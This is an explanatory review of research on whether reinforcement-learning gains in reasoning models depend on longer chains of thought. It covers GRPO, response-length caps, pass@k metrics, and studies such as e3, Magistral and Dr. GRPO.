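# Whether reasoning models need long chains of thought to gain from reinforcement learning

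## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, and three senses of "necessary"

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. The usual way to improve one is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This training tends to make models more accurate. It often also makes them write far more, and researchers disagree about whether the extra writing causes the gain in accuracy or merely accompanies it. The answer matters because every additional word takes computing power, both in training and in use.

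The dispute goes back to a single training run, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a large base model, which had learned only to continue text from web pages and e-books, and applied reinforcement learning to it directly, with no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses to the training problems also grew steadily from hundreds of tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) to thousands, although the reward included no bonus for length.

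DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the responses and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was rare early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to reflect and to try other approaches. That may be right, but longer responses tend to contain more of every word, so a raw count is weak evidence that a larger share of the text went into checking.

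Many readers inferred from the two rising curves that longer reasoning caused the higher accuracy. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) describe the belief that high accuracy requires very long reasoning as widespread, but they reject it and treat the gain in accuracy and the growth in length as separate. The curves from one run are consistent with both views. To see what evidence would decide between them, one has to know how the training works.

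### Rollouts, checkers and caps

A model's chain of thought, or trace, is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training, including both the trace and the answer. Fatemi and colleagues describe the process as a game in which each token is a move. The position is the problem and everything the model has written so far, and the score stays at zero until the last move, when the checker grades the answer.

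A checker can be very simple. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a stored one, and for code, it runs the program against a set of tests. DeepSeek's checker used fixed rules of this kind and also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer inside the proper tags. Checkers make mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of one that compares answers character by character and so rejects 1/e² − 1/6 when the stored answer is (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. Such errors are less likely on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

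Response length affects the reward through the training cap, the largest number of tokens a rollout may contain, although the checker does not score length itself. When a rollout reaches the cap, the software cuts it off (truncation). A truncated rollout normally contains no final answer and so earns no reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced DeepSeek's training method, used a cap of 1,024 tokens. Caps have since grown much larger. R1-Zero's was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 from then on.

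DeepSeek reported that accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when it raised the cap on response length. This is the closest thing to an experiment in the run. A higher cap can raise accuracy without any learning, if responses that used to be cut off now reach their answers. It can also let the model learn from longer attempts. These effects cannot be separated here because there was no comparison run that kept the old cap.

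### How one group of rollouts changes the model

The training method from *DeepSeekMath*, which R1-Zero also used, is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Older methods train a second model to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO dispenses with it and compares several responses to the same problem with one another. For R1-Zero each training step took 32 problems with 16 rollouts apiece. If a group of *G* rollouts earns the rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

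$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where *r̄* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a brilliant step in a failed attempt goes down along with the rest.

In a group of four responses, two might be right, one wrong, and one cut off by the cap. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a higher cap would have let the fourth response finish correctly, raising the cap changes the rewards to 1, 1, 0 and 1, the mean to 0.75 and the standard deviation to about 0.43.

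| Response | Outcome | Advantage | Advantage with a higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | +1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | right | +1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | wrong | −1 | −1.73 |
| 4 | cut off; right if given room | −1 | +0.58 |

The fourth response is the same text in both columns up to the cut, but training pushes the model away from it under the low cap, as hard as from the wrong answer, and towards it under the higher cap. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, identifies this as a source of noise, because the default punishment can fall on sound reasoning just for being long. It leaves cut-off responses out of the update, a remedy that *EasyPPO* (2026) also discusses. This removes the −1 for response 4, but it also removes the direct pressure to finish in time. Two experiments with the same cap can therefore differ a good deal, depending on whether the recipe punishes cut-off responses or ignores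 them.

It is worse if the cap cuts off all four responses, because every reward is then zero, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem about which answers are right. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) counts such groups among the main difficulties of training under a tight cap. Apart from the cap, the way a training loss handles right and wrong responses can itself favour longer responses.

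### What accuracy means here: pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers report the results of this training mostly as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right. Since a model gives different answers on different tries, they estimate it by sampling many times and averaging; DeepSeek drew 64 responses to each AIME problem. The companion measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, then

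$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

In practice *p* is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The standard correction draws *n* samples, counts the *c* correct ones, and works out how often a random choice of *k* from the *n* would contain no correct answer:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

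The group of four above has two right answers, so its pass@1 is 50%. Only one of its six possible pairs (the wrong response with the cut-off one) lacks a right answer, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. The uncorrected formula would give 75%.

We keep two measures because pass@1 can rise for different reasons. A model that solves a problem on one try in ten already has a pass@64 of 99.9% on it. Training that lifts it to nine tries in ten raises its pass@1 from 10% to 90% but barely changes its pass@64. The model has become more reliable on a problem it could already solve, which is different from solving one it could not solve before, and the need for long reasoning might differ between the two.

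Response length also affects the measurement. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, points out that every pass@1 score comes from a test with a token budget, and that an unfinished response counts as a failure. A model can score higher on such a test by finishing more often, even if the answers it finishes are no better, and it can score lower by thinking past the budget.

### Short-answer bases and thinking bases

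Researchers have run experiments on length starting from two kinds of model. A short-answer base has had no training on long reasoning and typically answers in a few hundred tokens, or somewhat over a thousand on hard mathematics. A thinking base already writes long traces before the experiment's reinforcement learning begins, usually because its makers trained it to imitate a stronger model's traces (distillation). R1-Zero started from a short-answer base, whereas all twenty trained models in Yang's main comparison started from thinking bases.

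The gap in length is large. *Retro-Search* (2025) gives response lengths for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and for the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Over seven benchmarks, the original averages about 1,200 tokens and the distilled version about 6,800. On AIME 2024, the figures are about 1,500 and 12,600. DeepSeek built the distilled version from the original without reinforcement learning, so imitation alone accounts for the difference. Smaller models show a similar gap. The counts that Fatemi and colleagues report for MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, average roughly 560 tokens for a short-answer model of 1.5 billion parameters and 4,900 for a distilled one of the same size.

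This difference between base models affects how to interpret nearly every result about length. On AIME problems, for example, a 4,000-token cap will seldom affect the short-answer 7B model but will constantly cut off the distilled one. If reinforcement learning shortens a thinking base's output without reducing accuracy, then some of the text was surplus. This doesn't show that a model could have acquired the skill without long traces, because this one learned it from long traces before the experiment began.

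A base model that gives short answers may already have learned more about long reasoning than those answers suggest. Reinforcement learning that starts directly from a base model is called "zero RL". *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tried it on ten base models and cautions that the popular Qwen2.5 family shows strong self-reflection before any such training. DeepSeek similarly acknowledged that the web pages in the training data for R1-Zero's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model had probably already been trained on a good deal of machine reasoning.

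### Three claims under one word

"Reasoning models need long chains of thought" can mean at least three things.

1. Growth is necessary: accuracy cannot rise in training unless responses lengthen as it does.
2. Room is necessary: training must allow long rollouts, whatever the average response looks like.
3. Length in use is necessary: the finished model must write long traces when it answers, or it loses what it gained.

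People easily confuse the three senses of "necessary", but they are independent. If a model goes from 20% to 60% accuracy in a run with a cap of 16,000 tokens, other facts about the run could still vary in several ways.

For example, a model's average response might grow from 600 to 1,500 tokens during training while its accuracy rises from 20% to 60%. If accuracy stays at 20% whenever engineers repeat the run with the average held at 600 tokens, the growth was necessary. But if no rollout ever passed 3,000 tokens, a cap of 3,000 would have worked just as well, so training didn't need room for long rollouts. And if a little further training brings responses back to 600 tokens while accuracy stays at 60%, the finished model doesn't need long responses either.

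In another possible case, the average response stays at 600 tokens throughout training, but an occasional rollout runs to 10,000 tokens and solves a problem that no short attempt had solved. The reward reinforces the approach, and the model soon learns to carry it out in 600 tokens. With a 3,000-token cap, the same run would never produce those rare successes, and accuracy would not improve. Room for long rollouts is therefore necessary in this case, even though the average length does not grow and the finished model produces no long traces.

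In a last version, training starts from a thinking base that writes 8,000 tokens per test problem both before and after training, so growth in length is not necessary. A second run, with rollouts capped at 3,000 tokens and practice problems easy enough to fit within the cap, also produces a model that scores 60% on the test, so long rollouts in training are not necessary either. But if the engineers limit the finished model to 3,000 tokens per test problem, its score falls back to 20%, so long chains of thought are necessary only when the model is used.

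R1-Zero's curves show that length grew alongside accuracy, but not that the growth was necessary. The jump at step 8,200 is a hint that room for longer chains was necessary. The curves offer no evidence on whether long chains are necessary in use, since they include no test of the finished model under a tighter limit.

### Telling a cause from a by-product

More runs like R1-Zero would do little to show why length and accuracy rise together, because at least three explanations fit that pattern. Longer chains of thought might improve accuracy, training might raise length and accuracy separately, or a more capable model might use longer methods because it can now complete them. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that controls the length of the chain of thought directly and measures the effect on accuracy.

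The most direct test holds length fixed during training. If accuracy still rises, growth in length was not necessary, at least for that model and those problems. A weaker test compares the model before and after training at the same token budget. This removes the advantage of a larger budget during evaluation, but not the effects of having trained with one.

Training with a low cap on response length tests whether reinforcement learning needs room for long chains of thought. If a capped run matches an uncapped one, the long rollouts were unnecessary. A worse result is harder to interpret, because the capped run may have lost useful reasoning, or it may only have lost its training signal because of cut-off responses and empty groups, as in the worked example.

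Researchers can also penalise length gradually, so that a correct answer earns less reward the longer it is. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) varied only the method and strength of length control for each starting model, keeping the training data, number of steps and 16,000-token cap the same. They chose the cap so that fewer than one rollout in ten would hit it at the start, to limit the effect of truncation on the results. The starting models included some already trained to think and a base model without that training. A penalty applied from the first step bears on whether responses need to grow during training, while one applied after a model's main training bears on whether it needs long responses in use.

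Finally, researchers can reward longer responses and see whether accuracy also rises. If it does not, length alone is not sufficient. Length could still be necessary, because a model can earn the reward by padding its responses, and padding doesn't show what a long and useful chain of thought would have done.

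## The view that longer reasoning is how reinforcement learning improves models

Some researchers think responses lengthen in training because the model is learning to search. A model that used to write out one solution learns to try something, check it, drop it if it fails and try something else, within a single response. Each step uses tokens, so more steps make the response longer, and they also make it more likely to end in a right answer. Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Magistral*, a report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning models, call longer responses the main resource behind their models' improvement. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, call the skill of searching within a response in-context exploration, and they propose a mechanism and test its parts.

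They also propose a demanding test of whether a model has learned to search: it should keep improving when it gets more tokens than it ever had in training, which they call extrapolation. By this standard, most models had not learned much. Setlur and colleagues ran ten open reasoning models on AIME 2025 and found only minor gains between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The models trained with reinforcement learning did not extrapolate much better than one that had only been trained to imitate R1's traces. Their claim is therefore about what reinforcement learning can do under the right conditions, and most of *e3* is about finding those conditions.

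### More attempts or better ones

The theory starts from a very simple model. A response consists of up to *k* attempts at the problem, each of which fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model checks every attempt without error and stops at the first right one. It fails only if all *k* attempts fail, so

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - p^k$$

This is the pass@k formula, except that *p* is now the chance of failure and the model itself must identify and submit the correct attempt.

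| Chance that an attempt fails | Attempts allowed | Success | Average attempts made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 67% | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 89% | 4.5 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 67% | 1 |

If *p*, the chance that an attempt fails, is 0.8, going from one attempt to five raises the success rate from 20% to 67%. Training that lowers *p* to 0.33 achieves the same 67% with a single attempt. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise accuracy by increasing the number of attempts, which makes responses longer, or by lowering *p*, which tends to shorten them because the model finds a right answer sooner and stops.

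This result depends heavily on the check being perfect. If the model cannot tell right attempts from wrong ones and submits one at random, it succeeds 20% of the time no matter how many attempts it makes. A mediocre check raises the success rate only up to a limit. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also a quarter of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of ending the search correctly and a 20% chance (a quarter of 80%) of ending it wrongly, so the success rate cannot exceed 50%.

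The attempts also have to differ. Setlur and colleagues print a trace from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The numbers are 14, 37, 56, 61 and 65, and the target is 466. The model reaches the target at its twenty-fourth numbered step, with 37 × 14 − 56 + 65 − 61, but seven of the earlier steps end at the same wrong total, 233. Those repeats made the response longer without making it more likely to succeed. Training made the Countdown model much less likely to repeat the attempt it had just made.

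### Checking has to be easier than solving

If this theory is right, longer responses should help only where a model checks answers better than it produces them. Setlur and colleagues call this difference the verification-generation gap, and it is their main example of a "chaining asymmetry". A model chains two skills if applying the second to the output of the first raises its average reward, even though a perfect solver would never need the second.

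Countdown has a large gap between the difficulty of finding an answer and that of checking it, because finding an equation can take dozens of tries and checking one takes a line of arithmetic. The gap is small for multiplying two five-digit numbers, because the surest way to check the product is to work it out again. The researchers trained Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama models on both tasks under several training caps. In a third condition, they first fine-tuned the model on multiplications in which stronger models had checked their intermediate products, then applied reinforcement learning.

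| Task | As the training cap rose | With more tokens at test than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | accuracy rose at each step from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and responses grew clearly longer | steady gains at 8 to 16 times the cap |
| Multiplication | accuracy rose from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, then levelled off; length fluctuated well below the cap | at most 2% better with 16 times the tokens |
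| Multiplication, after lessons in checking | responses grew longer again | clear gains |

The theory predicts this pattern, but the third condition is a weaker control than it appears. A model that copies a stronger model's traces learns to check, and it probably also learns a longer layout and more careful arithmetic. Fine-tuning a second model on the same traces with the checks deleted would have separated the effect of checking from the effects of the other two. For Countdown, Setlur and colleagues also started from a model that other researchers had already fine-tuned, not a plain short-answer base. So in both tasks where responses grew longer and the extra length helped, the model had been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning began. The experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies an existing tendency to check, but much weaker evidence that it creates one.

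A different measurement on Countdown shows more directly that the extra length was useful. It compared a single response with sixteen rounds of trying and checking to two separate responses with eight rounds each, so the total number of attempts was the same. As training went on, the single long response increasingly did better. If the later attempts made no use of the earlier ones, the two should have done about equally well.

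### How wrong answers make responses longer

The reward includes no bonus for making more attempts, so something else in the training has to produce them. Setlur and colleagues think it is the part of the update that comes from wrong answers. The negative advantage of a failed response also applies to the special token that ends it, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. Since probabilities sum to one, some other continuation becomes more likely, such as "Wait" and a fresh attempt. If that attempt succeeds, the positive advantage reinforces the whole longer response. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) adds a similar incentive to the reward itself by penalising wrong answers that are too short.

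To test the idea, they removed the negative part of the update, so that the model learned only from its right answers. On Countdown, the number of attempts and the length of responses then levelled off, and accuracy was lower. The model also tried fewer distinct equations over the course of training. On competition mathematics, the version without the negative part more often ended up repeating itself when it had extra tokens. When the test budget doubled, the two versions also differed more on the hardest problems, which a much larger model, QwQ-32B, had failed in all 32 tries.

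Removing the negative part made little difference to accuracy or the number of checks on plain multiplication, but it greatly reduced both on multiplication after lessons in checking. This is stronger evidence than the Countdown result alone, because a general benefit from learning from mistakes would have appeared in both versions of the task.

They also built a small learner that, at each step, either picks one of 100 actions, only one of which is right, or stops. At first it stopped too readily. With the negative part of the update, its average response grew from 15 actions to 45, until it had found the right action often enough to learn it. It then learned to choose that action immediately, and its reward rose while its responses got shorter. Without the negative part, neither length nor reward improved.

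In the theory's simplest case, then, the learner needs long responses only until it discovers the answer. Responses would need room to grow during training, and would need to grow, but they would not have to stay long afterwards. Setlur and colleagues did not see this later shortening in their language models, and they suggest that shortcuts to a right answer are much harder to find in real problems. That may be so, but a longer training run might also have found some.

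Other studies have confirmed that wrong answers drive the growth in response length. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models, one of which was already a thinking model, on only their right answers or only their wrong ones. Training on right answers alone made responses shorter, and training on wrong answers alone made them longer. Neither worked as well as training on both. One base model started guessing without any reasoning when trained only on its right answers, and eventually wrote garbled text when trained only on its wrong ones. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same effect on length for open-ended questions.

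The added text may not be search. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) also used Countdown and traced an early burst of growth entirely to the updates from wrong answers. But in their runs, the model kept generating text after giving its final answer, so the extra tokens could not improve that answer. The model was still too weak to solve the puzzles and earned at most 0.1 for correct formatting. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnified these tiny differences in reward by up to twenty times. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way finished at 60% average accuracy, compared with 85% without the division, though a 3-billion-parameter model showed no such loss.

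Training on the same game with the same kind of update thus led to useful attempts in one laboratory and useless trailing text in another. Punishing wrong answers makes a model less likely to stop. What it writes instead depends on what it can already do, so Setlur and colleagues treat an existing ability to check answers as a precondition.

### Raising the cap together with the difficulty

Even a model that can check its work needs enough tokens to do so. Setlur and colleagues trained models on easy mathematics problems with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model trained at 4,000 tokens had the best accuracy when the test also allowed 4,000, but it did not improve as the test limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000. Long rollouts make updates noisy, and the model trained at 16,000 tokens did worse when tested at 16,000 than the one trained at 8,000.

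The 4,000-token result counts against the strong version of the view. Reinforcement learning evidently improved the model's short responses, and did so more than training with a higher token limit. In terms of the simple model, a tight cap leads training to lower *p* instead of raising *k*, as Setlur and colleagues also say. They object that a model trained this way does not benefit from extra tokens later.

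The difficulty of the training problems also matters. With a training cap of 8,000 tokens, using only easy problems gave the best result on AIME 2025 at 32,000 tokens, although AIME problems resemble the hard ones. On hard problems, the cap cuts off or punishes many long attempts that might have succeeded, and the model learns to commit early. Training only on easy problems was better only when the test allowed more tokens than training did. On a test with the same mix of difficulties as the full training set and an 8,000-token limit, the model trained on the full mix scored 58.9% and the one trained on easy problems scored 54.3%.

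Their remedy is to raise difficulty and cap together. At each stage they choose the smallest cap *B*, above a sensible minimum, for which doubling the budget would help only a little:

$$J(2B) \le \kappa \, J(B)$$

Here *J*(*B*) is the current model's accuracy on that stage's problems with *B* tokens, and κ is a tolerance, set to 1.2. Suppose a model scores 20% with 4,000 tokens, 30% with 8,000 and 34% with 16,000. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 multiplies accuracy by 1.5, so 4,000 is too tight. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 multiplies it by only 1.13, so the rule gives 8,000. On Countdown, this joint schedule beat both raising the cap alone and raising the difficulty alone under a fixed cap.

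The main run started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. Training began on easy problems with responses capped at 8,000 tokens, then moved to medium and hard problems with a cap of 16,000. The model was tested with up to 32,000 tokens, twice the largest training cap, and its accuracy on AIME 2025, a high-school math competition, kept rising up to that limit.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
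|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 35.5% | 43.8% | +8.3 |
| AIME 2025, pass@32 | 65.2% | 67.2% | +2.0 |
| HMMT 2025, pass@1 | 22.2% | 24.7% | +2.5 |
| HMMT 2025, pass@32 | 54.9% | 56.1% | +1.2 |

At the time, these were the best scores for a model under 2 billion parameters. Extra tokens also helped the model more when it produced them on its own than when the researchers appended "Wait" to its output to make it continue.

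Setlur and colleagues interpret the pass@32 figures as a sign that training led the model to new solutions, rather than only making it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The figures are weak evidence for this, since AIME has 30 problems a year and two percentage points is less than one problem. Most of the gain is also in pass@1, which could rise from better first attempts as easily as from more attempts.

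Members of the same group later reported a limit to this extrapolation. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) write that curricula of this kind improve performance up to about three or four times a model's training budget, after which it usually plateaus. They attribute this to the reward. Unfinished rollouts earn nothing, so training teaches a model to finish before the cap, and a model that does run past it tends to repeat itself.

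One alternative breaks the reasoning into rounds. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of a paragraph or two, discards the trace and starts again from the summary. On the November 2025 round of HMMT, a 4-billion-parameter model using ordinary reasoning scored 39.8%, and 48.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning with a 32,000-token cap. With the loop of summaries and a total budget of 192,000 tokens, the original model scored 56.7% without further training and 66.3% after reinforcement learning designed for the loop.

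This partly supports the view. Spending far more tokens on checking and revising did help, and Wu and colleagues found that the model most often used a summary to verify the previous result. But no single stretch of reasoning in training had to be anywhere near as long as the total at inference. Allowing very long rollouts is apparently not the only way to teach a model to use a large token budget.

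### Magistral's "length direction"

*Magistral* examines the question by studying a model's weights. Mistral trained its larger model, Magistral Medium, by reinforcement learning without any reasoning traces to imitate, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. Rastogi and colleagues analyzed length in a 24-billion-parameter model, also trained by reinforcement learning alone.

They began with the checkpoints, the copies of the model's weights saved during training. One can treat each checkpoint as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Principal-component analysis finds the directions in which such points are most spread out. The researchers took the top two, *c*₁ and *c*₂, and created new models by shifting the final weights *w*\* by various amounts along them:

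$$w(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = w^* + \alpha_1 c_1 + \alpha_2 c_2$$

Each new model answered the same 512 problems 16 times, and the researchers recorded its average reward and average response length. They found what they call a "length" direction, along which responses get longer and rewards get higher until the responses reach the length penalty and the cap.

Among models whose responses averaged between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, reward (excluding the length penalty) rose with the logarithm of response length. Each doubling in length therefore added the same amount of reward, so going from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens gained as much as going from 1,500 to 3,000 but took twice as many extra tokens.

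The growth could come from a bias in the loss. The original GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by that response's length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and some researchers think this alone makes responses longer. Mistral's version adds up the loss over all tokens in a group and divides by the group's total length, which removes that bias. Rastogi and colleagues also compared three ways of scaling the advantages and saw no significant effect on how fast length grew. The *e3* runs on language models also weight tokens equally, but the miniature learner averages over each response, so the bias could have contributed to the growth of its responses from 15 actions to 45.

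Ruling out this bias does not show that length produced the reward. The Magistral analysis changed the model's weights rather than setting the length of its responses, and both length and reward changed as a result. The directions come from the checkpoints of a run in which the model's responses were getting longer and better at the same time, so a model further along the main direction has more of everything that training taught, including any improvement in its algebra. The plot would look much the same if length were a by-product, so it is the same kind of evidence as the pair of rising curves from R1-Zero.

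Testing the final model at a fixed token budget would help show how much of the gain comes from longer reasoning and how much from better reasoning. One could limit it to 1,500 tokens and compare its score with those of models that write 1,500 tokens without a limit. If it scored far higher, much of the gain would come from better reasoning, though a poor score might only mean that the limit cut off its responses before they were finished.

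Mistral also took steps to keep responses growing. While training Magistral Medium, it twice raised the length a response could reach without penalty, from 16,000 to 24,000 tokens and then to 32,000. It said the increases were meant to keep length from stagnating. As the model improved, Mistral moved it to harder problems, which tend to need longer solutions. Mistral also prompted the model to think for "as long as you want". These choices make it hard to treat the growth as a spontaneous result of training, and Mistral reports no parallel run in which the limit stayed at 16,000.

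One of Mistral's failed experiments comes a little closer to testing this view. Mistral tried giving partial credit on programming problems, based on the share of tests a program passed. After 250 steps, responses had lengthened less than under the all-or-nothing reward, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, was 2% lower. This result is equally consistent with the idea that treating failures more harshly leads to longer and better reasoning and with Mistral's suggestion that partial credit rewards incorrect programs.

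### Whether training improves the first answer or the later ones

Under the simple model, if reinforcement learning works by adding attempts, the trained model should more often begin with a wrong answer and then correct it, whereas if it works by improving attempts, the first answer should get better. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked at eight reasoning models, including Magistral Small, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find each possible answer in a trace, and human readers judged 94% of a sample of these identifications to be correct.

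Over 90% of the stretches of reasoning between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% of these stretches turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

They then compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reasoning by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, they rose by 4.6 and 0.3. On a literal reading of the simple model, training lowered *p* and gained almost nothing from a higher *k*.

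This is the strongest evidence against the simple version of the view, but it is compatible with a subtler one. Both models were thinking bases, so they may have learned to make repeated attempts before reinforcement learning started. A model can also make several attempts before it reaches a first answer. In Countdown, every failed attempt produces a visible total that can be counted. In competition mathematics, a model may abandon two approaches before it has any answer to write down, and Kang and colleagues would count all of that as work towards the first answer. On the harder AIME problems, the first candidate did come later in the trace. Their result shows that the models gained little from second-guessing finished answers, but searching also includes the approaches a model tries and abandons before it has an answer.

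They also found that long traces can be useful training data even when the later parts correct very little. They fine-tuned two models on traces cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and nearly all of the difference was in their first answers. These models used no more tokens than the others to reach a first answer, although they wrote over 5,000 more afterwards. This was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but long reasoning in the training data still improved the answers the models reached before their own extra reasoning began.

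## The view that longer reasoning is a by-product of training

Other researchers accept that responses grow during training but deny that the growth makes models better. They trace it to the formula that averages the loss over tokens, to the way wrong answers affect the decision to stop, or to the choice of training problems. If they are right, accuracy could rise without responses getting longer, and a finished model would not need long traces either. To make this case, they have to show both that the growth has a cause unrelated to reasoning and that accuracy still rises without it.

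### Dividing by length

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the original loss first averages over the tokens in each response and only then over the responses in the group. Leaving aside a safeguard against very large updates, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\left(\rho_{i,1} + \rho_{i,2} + \dots + \rho_{i,n_i}\right)$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens in response *i*, and ρ is the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Each token therefore has weight *A*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ, so training penalizes each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token one.

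| Response | Advantage | Weight per token | Weight without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −1 |
| wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −1 |
| right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +1 |
| right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +1 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by response length favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the right ones. A wrong answer can become more likely if it is penalised less than average, because probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose the first token of a response decides between two equally likely wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Their weights are −0.01 and −0.001, and the average is −0.0055. The short answer's weight is below the average, so that answer becomes less likely, while the long answer's weight is above it, so that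 answer becomes more likely. Without the division, both weights are −1 and neither answer becomes more likely than the other.

The bias's net effect on response length depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that hard training problems produce more wrong rollouts, so the bias should lengthen responses until the model can solve most of the problems.

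Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes GRPO's division by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. They compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model that gives short answers, using problems from the MATH training set. With both methods, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept growing but Dr. GRPO's did not. The two trained models reached similar accuracy on five test sets, but the one trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers. Reward and response length also rose together when a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining was trained with GRPO, and Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length.

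This is good evidence that the growth in length after the reward had stopped improving quickly was useless. The early growth remained after the correction, and it also appeared in Mistral's Magistral runs, whose loss does not favour long wrong answers in this way. So the bias can't fully explain the two rising curves.

The comparison also mixes in a second change, because Dr. GRPO drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) examines this change in a simulation of 6,000 problems, each represented only by the model's chance of solving it. Problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time accounted for 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO therefore learns a little less from very hard problems, which tend to draw long answers, and this might explain a small part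 of the difference in length.

The bias also occurs outside GRPO. Several teams that reproduced R1-Zero's growth in length used PPO, an older method whose published formula does not divide by response length. Liu and colleagues inspected five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found the division in all of them. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every batch has the same length and dividing by it is harmless. Dr. GRPO has since become a standard remedy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends it to anyone whose responses get longer while accuracy stays the same.

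### When removing the bias makes responses longer

In a later study, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that the same division had the opposite effect in GSPO, making responses shorter. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the old and new probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. Both methods ignore parts of an update that would move a probability too far, but GSPO ignores entire responses. With the usual settings, it discards more wrong responses than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and the division favours the short ones among them.

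LUSPO multiplies each response's loss by the response's length, which cancels the division by length. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text, changing only the loss. In a second comparison, they added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of harder mathematics problems, to the original mix of science questions and diagrams.

| Loss | Training problems | Response length in training | Average over six test sets |
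|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | – | – | 39.2% |
| GRPO | original mix | grew | 44.0% |
| GSPO | original mix | fell sharply | 43.6% |
| GSPO | with harder mathematics | grew | 43.6% |
| LUSPO | original mix | stayed stable | 45.6% |
| LUSPO | with harder mathematics | longer than with GSPO | 45.9% |

The two GSPO rows and the GRPO row are some of the best evidence for the by-product view. Reasoning got longer in two of these runs and shorter in one, but the average accuracy gain was between 4.4 and 4.8 points in all three. At least for this model, accuracy could rise without longer reasoning.

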